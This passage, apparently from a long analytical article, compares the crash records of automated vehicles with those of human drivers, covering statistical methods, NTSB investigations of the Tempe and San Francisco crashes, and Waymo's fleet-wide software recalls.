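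A deeper weakness is that the companies write the descriptions. According to the fields recording where the vehicles touched, the computer driver hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The language model classified only 7 of these the same way, although it was instructed to ignore fault and use only the geometry of the contact. Jang therefore calculated the striking ratio from the fixed fields. The descriptions also omit details. Companies named a police agency in a fixed field for 512 crashes, but the model classified 240 of these as too minor for a police report, almost always because the description didn't mention the police.

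Tow counts can be similarly misleading. A company often tows a robotaxi that cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Counting every tow as a sign of a serious crash made backing crashes look ten times as common among computer drivers as among people. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

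Empty cars affected severity here too. Somebody was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the computer drivers' crashes, but the computer drivers' figure was 44% when the automated vehicle had passengers. Jang concluded that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

### Dawn, dusk and turns

A well-known earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) concluded that automated vehicles were 5.25 times as likely as human-driven vehicles to crash at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely to crash during turns.

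The design was a matched case-control study, which medical researchers often use to find the causes of a disease. Here the "cases" were 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each case with five human crashes at the same or a similar location, and also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then calculated an odds ratio for each circumstance:

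odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Here a is the share of automated-vehicle crashes in which the circumstance was present, and b is the same share for human crashes. This is a simplified version, because the study's statistical model also accounts for the matching and the other circumstances.

This design includes only crashes, so the odds ratio does not measure crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning, and a computer driver has 32 crashes over the same distance. If the odds ratio for turning is 2, about 11 of the computer's 32 crashes happen while turning. That is a larger share than for human drivers, but still only about half as many turning crashes.

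A lower overall crash rate cannot explain the dawn and dusk result, because an odds ratio of 5.25 is large enough to outweigh it. If 5 of the 100 human crashes happened at dawn or dusk, the computer driver would have about 7 at those times. But the estimate is fragile, because its interval runs from 2.55 to 10.79 and controlling for the time of day leaves little variation in daylight from which to estimate the effect. In the full data, which also include driver assistance, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human ones. Low sun is a plausible problem for cameras, so a better test using mileage by time of day would be worthwhile.

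The data also include crashes that happened in conventional mode, when a person was driving the automated vehicle. Automated vehicles hit human-driven ones from behind in 67 crashes, and 72% of these happened in conventional mode. Abdel-Aty and Ding also compared company reports of minor contacts with police reports of more serious crashes.

Their result for turns need not conflict with Jang's, because a robotaxi that is bumped after stopping halfway through a right turn was turning but did not cross oncoming traffic. Jang did not try to reconcile the two studies case by case.

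### Crashes from behind

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings gave no source for her figure that automated cars have rear-end collisions at twice the human rate. Years earlier, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) reported a similar figure in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, finding that conventional cars hit automated test cars from behind at twice the rate they hit each other from behind. Their data came from only 26 crash reports from 2014 to early 2017, and companies testing automated cars had to report bumps that human drivers could ignore.

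IIHS, by contrast, estimated that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars. The interval for the rate ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, so there may be no difference, but a doubled rate is well outside it. However, rear-end hits made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes. Some of the dispute may therefore come from confusing a share with a rate, although Cummings may have had older data on other companies in mind.

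Even at a lower rate, some of these crashes could be the computer driver's fault. The law usually blames the driver behind, often rightly. In August 2026, according to Waymo, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. The driver was cited for following too closely (Metzger (2026), *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). A human driver who yielded in the same way could also have been hit.

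The hard-braking crashes of Zoox's vehicles show that the car in front can also contribute to a crash. Teoh and colleagues looked for this in 53 front-to-rear crashes, which include other companies' vehicles and supervised vehicles. They judged the automated vehicle to be the primary or possible primary contributor in 7 of them, although it had hit another vehicle in only 3. So in at least 4 crashes, they thought an automated vehicle that had not hit another vehicle might be mostly responsible.

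An automated vehicle can also contribute to a crash by behaving legally but unexpectedly. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 analysis of twelve early crashes in California, blamed the automated vehicle for only one of them. It attributed most of the others to drivers who had expected the automated vehicle to do something else. For example, a driver watching for a gap in traffic may assume that the car ahead will take it, and hit that car when it hesitates, even though its brakes and sensors are working properly.

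Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, cite work by Lee and others finding that automated vehicles were more prone to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than when a person was driving them. This comparison is useful because the vehicle looks the same to the driver behind in both modes. But safety drivers may take over in particular kinds of traffic, which could also affect the result.

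The same issue affects Jang's striking ratio, which assumes that the number of times a vehicle gets hit from behind mainly reflects how much it drives. If abrupt braking leads to some of those collisions, the ratio makes computer drivers look better at avoiding the vehicle ahead than they are. To check for this bias, Jang compared how often vehicles were stationary when hit from behind. The share was 52% for computer drivers and 65% for people, and Jang saw no evidence of bias. The test is weak, since a car that brakes for a shadow may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

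A car can be hit from behind less often overall even if its unnecessary braking causes some of those crashes, because smoother driving at other times may prevent even more. To identify the crashes caused by unnecessary braking, researchers would need video and braking data from each crash, and would have to judge whether a good driver would have slowed down at that moment. The federal reports include neither video nor braking data.

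### Deaths and the rule of three

Crash records are weakest as evidence about deaths, because deaths are so rare per mile. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but a driver whose true rate of fatal crashes is well above zero could also have none over that distance.

Suppose the true rate is r fatal crashes per mile, and crashes happen independently. The probability of having none in n miles is

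P(none) = e^(−r × n)

A rate is hard to believe if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives r × n = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that

r < 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Waymo's 50 million miles, it gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes was therefore compatible with a rate almost three times the human one. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Showing a rate below the human one would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

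Waymo has since driven more than twice that distance, and the Los Angeles Times now lists three fatal crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco, a collision involving an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles killed a person and an animal. In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, was thrown into the road and died. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

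Three fatal crashes in about 300 million miles is 1 per 100 million, less than half the human rate of 2.2. At the human rate, we would expect between six and seven fatal crashes over that distance. But a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. The two rates also cover somewhat different cities and roads, and the newspaper's list may be incomplete.

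Waymo's figure of 1 has to be compared with the human figure of 2.2, because both count vehicles in fatal crashes, whoever caused them. If two cars crash and one person dies, the figure of 2.2 counts both cars, while the national rate of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles counts one death. Comparing Waymo with the national rate would make even this difference almost disappear.

If Waymo has really caused no fatal crashes, the rule of three still applies to the crashes it causes, and the upper limit is 3 fatal ones in 300 million miles, or 1 per 100 million. If human drivers are responsible for half of the fatal crashes they are involved in, they would cause 1.1 per 100 million miles. On that assumption, Waymo's record is only just long enough to show that it causes fewer fatal crashes than people do.

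Serious injuries provide much stronger evidence than deaths because they are more common. By June 2026, Waymo had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 58 expected at human rates. A driver that avoids so many serious injuries probably avoids deaths too, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. A rare failure at high speed could add deaths without noticeably changing the number of serious injuries.

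### Failures without a crash

Crash records do not include incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a street without crashing. IEEE Spectrum shows a Waymo that stopped traffic in San Francisco in February 2023 because someone had not fully closed its back door. Cruise's cars drove through active firefighting scenes, and in one case a firefighter had to break a window to move the car out of the way. These failures can delay an ambulance or a fire engine without damaging the robotaxi, and any death that followed would not be counted as a traffic death.

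Crash records omit near misses, such as when a cyclist swerves out of the way, and include illegal manoeuvres, such as passing a stopped school bus, only if they end in a collision. Such events are far more common than crashes, so counting them consistently could reveal a dangerous habit much sooner. But a robotaxi covered in cameras would record almost all of its own near misses, while most of those involving human drivers go unrecorded.

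The comparison even leaves out some collisions. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two other cars crash while avoiding it, Waymo doesn't count the crash in its rate, because nothing touched its car. Police records don't list vehicles that made no contact either, so the exclusion keeps the comparison fair. But the comparison can't show whether computer drivers cause more crashes among others than human drivers do.

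Conversely, many crashes in the count don't show how the computer drove. In CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, Waymo says its car was waiting at a traffic light when another vehicle pushed a police cruiser into it. The collision counts as an injury crash for Waymo whatever the investigation finds. The Los Angeles Times counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County this year, and the Waymo was stopped in 82 of them.

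We can't calculate a crash rate for most other companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that they have to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes in Cruise's driverless operation, nearly all of them in 2023. They judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 22% of these, compared with 16% for Waymo. That difference could easily be chance, because it is based on only 41 Cruise crashes and 64 Waymo crashes. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can work out whether its cars crashed more often than people did.

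## Investigations of single crashes

After a serious crash, investigators often have the video and braking data that crash records lack, along with a log of what the software detected and when. We can use these to trace an error through the steps of driving and ask what an attentive person would have done at each one.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system (ADS) killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and she was not at a crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

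The table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's category for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
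| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car's sensors worked well. Radar detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away, and lidar did so 0.4 seconds later. An attentive driver might have noticed her later than the sensors did, because the car was still leaving a curve under an overpass, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane.

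The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and this affected how it predicted her path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its category, which suggested where the object was likely to go. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions.

A simple prediction of where something will be is

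future position = current position + velocity × time

The software needed at least two positions to calculate an object's velocity, and after each change of category it had only one. It treated an unknown object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have covered about 5.5 metres in the last 3.9 seconds before impact, enough to get from the next lane into the car's. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software didn't predict that she would be fully in the car's way.

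A person might also have been unsure whether the dim figure was a cyclist or a pedestrian. But they would have seen it moving across the road, and they would not have forgotten that movement if they changed their mind about what it was. This is the best evidence from Tempe that a machine's error can differ in kind from a human one.

The next error was in planning. Uber had designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case it was a false alarm. The pause was also meant to let the safety driver take over, but the car didn't alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. The car had already slowed from 45 mph, but mostly because it was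 approaching a planned right turn.

When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 8.4 m/s². Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s², so immediate full braking might just have saved her, ignoring the short time brakes take to build up force. The software limited braking to 7 m/s², which would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph if the car had reached that rate at once.

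Removing the one-second pause would have made little difference by itself, because the software also let braking increase by only 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a collision less severe.

The car left the curve 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact, with a clear view of Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time. This limit looks too strict, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the time needed to stop from the 3.9 seconds, and a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. Based on distance, an attentive driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking.

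People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to research cited in an engineering review that Cruise (2024) released after a later crash. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have stopped just in time, and one who took 3 would have hit Herzberg at about 27 mph. So an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it much less severe.

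### Uber's safety driver

The safety driver was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. It had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely reviewed the video, and it had no dedicated safety manager.

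In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this choice of probable cause. He argues that people inevitably lose vigilance after dozens of uneventful trips around the same route, and that the NTSB recognised this but blamed the driver anyway. He has a point, since the NTSB's report says that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it improves. But watching television at the wheel is more than a lapse in attention. Earlier that night, on the same stretch of road, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

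Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, the built-in system avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but when a British test centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo also either stopped or slowed significantly.

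A feature that Volvo sold to ordinary drivers would probably have handled this emergency better than Uber's experimental software did. The Tempe crash is therefore evidence about one immature system in 2018, and it would be a mistake to treat that system's faults as typical of computer drivers.

### San Francisco, October 2023: the first impact

On October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but had to stop in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph.

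The most detailed account is the engineering review that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent and released with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the law firm represented both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Many passages in the public version of the engineering review are also blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses the same documents but is much more critical of the robotaxi.

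Sensing and perception worked at first, and the software detected the woman and correctly classified her as a pedestrian about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. The error was in prediction. The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own. Among 50 road users there are 1,225 pairs that could collide, so checking every pair would add a lot of computation, but checking the few pairs nearest the car would have been enough here.

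An attentive person might have noticed a woman stranded in front of a moving car and slowed down. Exponent expected some drivers to recognise the danger and others to miss it because of glare, because the pillar beside the windscreen blocked their view, or because they did not expect a collision in the next lane.

Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for more than doubling its speed while the woman was still crossing its own lane. This may have broken a California rule on taking care around pedestrians in crosswalks. However, the software had correctly predicted that she would leave the lane in time, and the Nissan's driver was accelerating too. The robotaxi's more serious mistake was to keep accelerating after she stopped with traffic on both sides of her.

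The woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently, and it didn't command the brakes until 0.25 seconds before impact. It was responding to something in the space ahead that it hadn't reliably identified as a person.

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided the collision. But that leaves no time to recognise that somebody has landed in the road. If recognition had taken 0.3 seconds, and the car had then braked at 7 m/s² after a mechanical delay of 0.2 seconds, it would have hit her at about 13 mph. The software had to respond to the Nissan's collision, 2.9 seconds before the car's own, to avoid her with time to spare.

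According to the review's summary, the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had responded to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that about two seconds passed between the first collision and the last moment to brake.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a person would need 2 to 3 seconds to respond and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop, a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. This calculation has the same problem as the NTSB's for Tempe. A driver who braked 2 seconds after the first collision would have started 0.9 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. But most people would have responded more slowly, so the conclusion is probably right.

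The first impact is therefore weak evidence that computer drivers err differently from human drivers, because the software did about as badly as an ordinary person would have. It should have done better, since it can react in a fraction of a second.

### San Francisco: the second movement

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath it. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

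The software detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system used could detect only her raised leg. The software would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place after a frontal impact, but it was designed to pull over after a side impact to avoid blocking traffic.

The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to pull over. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, even though its software had misinterpreted the impact.

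The failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this decision, because the collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person. She would not have been dragged if the software had located her correctly.

One of the robotaxi's side cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because of a mismatch between its wheel speeds, which the software interpreted as a vehicle malfunction. Without that mismatch, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

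The review that Cruise paid for concluded that an alert human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. People sometimes drive away after hitting somebody, as the Nissan's driver did that night, but usually to escape. The robotaxi moved because its software was following a procedure intended to make the road safer.

Neither this crash nor the one in Tempe involved a broken sensor. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to this crash, and Uber's system reported no failures during the Tempe trip. In both cases, the software worked as designed in a situation its engineers had not planned for well enough. Koopman reports that some Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical".

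In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company told NHTSA that with the update, the robotaxi "would have remained stationary" after the first stop. The recall covered what the cars did after a collision, so it did not fix the failure to anticipate the first impact.

### When the software and the supervisor both fail

Under driver assistance, a crash of this kind usually requires both the system and the driver to fail, because a person is supposed to be watching. Two crashes of Teslas on Autopilot are examples. In May 2016, one drove into a trailer that was crossing the road at Williston, Florida, which is the crash with the white truck and the bright sky in the Scientific American essay. In January 2018, another hit a fire truck parked on a freeway in Culver City, California.

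The trailer and the fire truck were large enough that an attentive driver would probably have seen either one in time. The NTSB included driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes.

A car that ignores more radar echoes from stationary objects, to avoid phantom braking, may also ignore a real fire truck. This is less dangerous if the driver is watching, so the chance of a crash depends on two things:

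chance of a crash = chance that the software misses the hazard × chance that the driver isn't watching when it does

Suppose the software misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and its driver isn't watching 10% of the time. One hazard in 10,000 then leads to a crash. If engineers make the software five times as reliable, but the driver comes to trust it and isn't watching half the time, the crash rate stays the same.

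These numbers are invented, but the NTSB cites research in which people were in fact worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely failed. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect when a driver has stopped paying attention.

The Tesla crashes show how a machine's mistake and a person's can combine, but they are poor evidence about robotaxis, which may have lidar and have no supervisor whose attention could lapse. The Tempe crash falls between the two cases because Uber was testing an ADS but relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes. That arrangement failed much as it did in the Teslas.

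### Human errors that sensors would avoid

Human drivers also miss things in plain view. In San Francisco, the woman had been standing in the Nissan's lane for about 1.8 seconds when the car hit her, and its brake lights came on only about 1.8 seconds after that. Cruise's software had been tracking her the whole time. It isn't clear whether the Nissan's driver was looking elsewhere or looked straight at her without noticing her.

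The second possibility is common, and traffic researchers call it "looked but failed to see". In a typical case, a driver waiting at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle, pulls out in front of it and afterwards insists the road was empty.

The geometry helps explain this. A motorcycle 0.8 metres wide and 80 metres away looks about as wide as the full moon. If it is approaching at 30 mph, its apparent width grows from 0.57 to 0.63 degrees during a half-second glance, which is easy to miss. If the two vehicles are on a collision course at steady speeds, the motorcycle also stays in the same direction from the driver, so it has no sideways movement to attract attention, and a windscreen pillar could hide it the whole time.

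Research cited in Cruise's engineering review found that drivers detect unexpected hazards later or miss them altogether, and that small size and low contrast make this worse. A driver checking for cars may see a gap between two cars and not notice the motorcycle in it.

An ADS with radar should handle this situation fairly easily, because its sensors keep measuring the motorcycle's approach after a person would have looked away. An engineer reading the sensor log would find pulling out in front of the motorcycle as strange as we find Uber's software discarding Herzberg's earlier positions.

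Both kinds of driver, however, can fail to use information they have, especially when they aren't prepared for what it shows. In Tempe, the lidar detected Herzberg repeatedly, and in San Francisco a camera recorded the trapped woman's legs, but neither car acted properly on the information. Similarly, light from the motorcycle reaches the human driver's eyes without affecting the decision to pull out. Uber's software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

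Human and computer drivers fail in different situations, and a computer's failures are probably more repeatable. If one person misses a motorcycle at a junction, the next may well see it. Uber's other Volvos ran the same software as the one that killed Elaine Herzberg, so they would have discarded her earlier positions in the same way.

### How often such failures happen

A crash investigation can establish how a failure happened, but a single case is very weak evidence of how often it happens. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. One fatal crash in 50,000 trips is statistically compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. This range is biased towards high rates, since we are counting trips on that route only because somebody died there.

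Earlier crashes would not have revealed the problem either. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two others, the test car hit a bent post and, after the safety driver had taken over, a parked car. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. Someone studying this record would have worried about rear-end collisions. Investigating a single crash in detail can therefore reveal a dangerous design that could not be found from a list of crashes.

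When NHTSA closed its investigation of Cruise in January 2025, it had 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Five ended in a collision, and three people were hurt. In all five, the vehicle had tried to avoid the pedestrian. But the reports covered only conflicts that Cruise had identified, so they can't be used to calculate how often its cars hit pedestrians they met.

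Striking crashes also attract more investigation. Suppose computer drivers have 1,000 crashes, of which 40 involve an error that no attentive person would make. If investigators write a detailed report on one in four of those 40 crashes and one in 200 of the others, they will publish 10 reports on the first group and about 5 on the second. Two-thirds of the reports would then describe errors that no attentive person would make, although only 4% of the crashes involve one.

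Both detailed ADS investigations in this section also concern old software, and Cruise has since closed. The NTSB's unfinished investigation of the Santa Monica collision may provide a similarly detailed account of Waymo's software.

Most frontal crashes of automated vehicles are much less dramatic. In slides from February 2026, NHTSA (2026) sorted 144 of them by what the vehicle hit. The vehicle hit a stationary or other object in 77% of them, a pedestrian or an animal in 15%, and a parked vehicle in 8%. The objects included debris, speed bumps, chains and the arms of automatic gates. Some of these crashes may be better evidence than the famous ones that automated vehicles err differently from human drivers, because an attentive person would usually notice a chain or a gate across the road.

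## Recalls and failures shared by a whole fleet

A shared failure is one fault that appears in many vehicles because they run the same software. For example, if one robotaxi fails to detect a chain across a driveway, every other car with that software may fail to detect it too.

Two Waymo cars had the same failure in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

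Waymo reported to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the persistent mismatch between the directions the two trucks were facing. The software presumably expected a vehicle at that angle to go where it was pointing.

Waymo called such an encounter exceptionally rare, which is probably true per mile. But Waymo's cars share a service area as well as software, so while the tow truck was still on the road, another car could meet it and make the same mistake.

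### Three failures or three thousand

Human errors are largely independent. If one driver misjudges the pickup, the next driver is only slightly more likely to do so. Suppose 3,000 people each meet the same awkward situation once, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. We would expect 3 failures, and would see more than 10 only about once in 3,400 repetitions. If one program drives all 3,000 cars, and the situation always triggers a fault in it, all 3,000 will fail.

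Human drivers and a program shared by a whole fleet can have the same average failure rate. Suppose 3,000 cars each meet 1,000 types of situation once, and the program has a fault that makes it fail in only one type. It then fails 3,000 times in 3 million encounters, or 1 in 1,000, the same rate as the human drivers. But the human drivers fail about 3 times in each type of situation, while all 3,000 of the program's failures occur in one type.

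Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if drivers fail independently and 1 if they all fail together. If each driver fails with probability p, then

chance that a second driver fails, given that the first did = p + ρ × (1 − p)

With p at 1 in 1,000, the second driver's chance of failing once the first has failed is 0.1% if ρ is 0, but about 10% if ρ is 0.1. One failure is therefore a much stronger warning about a fleet than about a group of people. The Phoenix collisions suggest a high correlation, but we can't calculate it from them because Waymo's filing omits how many of its other cars passed the pickup safely.

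Three thousand failures is the extreme case, because many real faults need several conditions at once or cause trouble in only a small share of encounters, and a company can stop its fleet after the first few failures.

### What Waymo recalled

A recall of robotaxi software does not have to take any cars off the road. Waymo owns its cars and sends them new software over the air, often before it files the recall. In all six filings in the table, the company estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect. That share is often much smaller in recalls of mechanical parts, because only some of the parts may have manufacturing defects.

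We can sort the faults into three kinds. A fault of seeing is a failure to detect something. In a fault of interpreting, the software detects something but misjudges what it is, what it means or how it will move. In a fault of deciding, the software detects and interprets the scene adequately but chooses a bad action.

| Recall | Vehicles | Kind of fault | Time from first known event to an update on every car |
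|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (February 2024) | 444 | Interpreting | 32 days |
| Utility pole (June 2024) | 672 | Interpreting | 16 days |
| Gates and chains (May 2025) | 1,212 | Seeing or deciding | About two years |
| Stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Interpreting and deciding | 56 days |
| Flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Deciding | Same day, but only limits on where and when cars drive |
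| Freeway construction zones (July 2026) | 3,871 | Interpreting and deciding | 79 days |

The pole recall followed a collision in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, when an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this could happen if the perception software gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the road. The score is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. It would help a car avoid braking needlessly for a plastic bag, but the car has no reason to steer around a pole with a low score. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

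Gates and chains took much longer to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with such barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed each collision to how the software either detected the barrier or responded to it, but didn't say how many fell into each group. Thin chains are hard for lidar and cameras to detect, so some of the collisions were probably perception failures. Waymo claimed only that the final update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of more collisions.

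The flood recall clearly involved a bad decision. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that this happened in San Antonio during severe weather.

Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. That might explain why the defect concerned faster roads, though Waymo gave no cause in the filing. Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. This reduces the danger by limiting where and when the cars drive, but it does not make the software better at deciding what to do about a flood.

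The construction-zone recall is the strongest evidence of shared failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cars entering closed freeway zones, 12 of them on two days. In Phoenix, one car drove past ramp closure signs on April 11 and five did so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

Waymo said its software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A person might also swerve between cones to avoid something, but seven people are unlikely to do it in the same region on the same day unless the road layout leads them to.

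The remedy improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in one. All of Waymo's driverless cars had it by June 29. Three cars still entered the closure near Burlingame in November, and California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Waymo then filed another recall for closed freeway lanes and had not finished a remedy by November 20, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

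Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, after some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. If the car moved because it could no longer see the officer, the fault was in interpretation, much like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded what it had already measured. A person told to wait would normally keep waiting if a truck passed in front of the officer.

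### Stopped school buses

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency thought that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

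A software release dated August 20 caused the fault by changing how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to block "priority vehicles" such as buses. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

The error began at the interpretation stage, when the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus. It became dangerous at the decision stage, because the software prioritized clearing the way over staying put. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in San Francisco also moved because of a procedure meant to keep traffic flowing. Human drivers who pass school buses are more likely to be inattentive or impatient, so the same violation can have a different cause.

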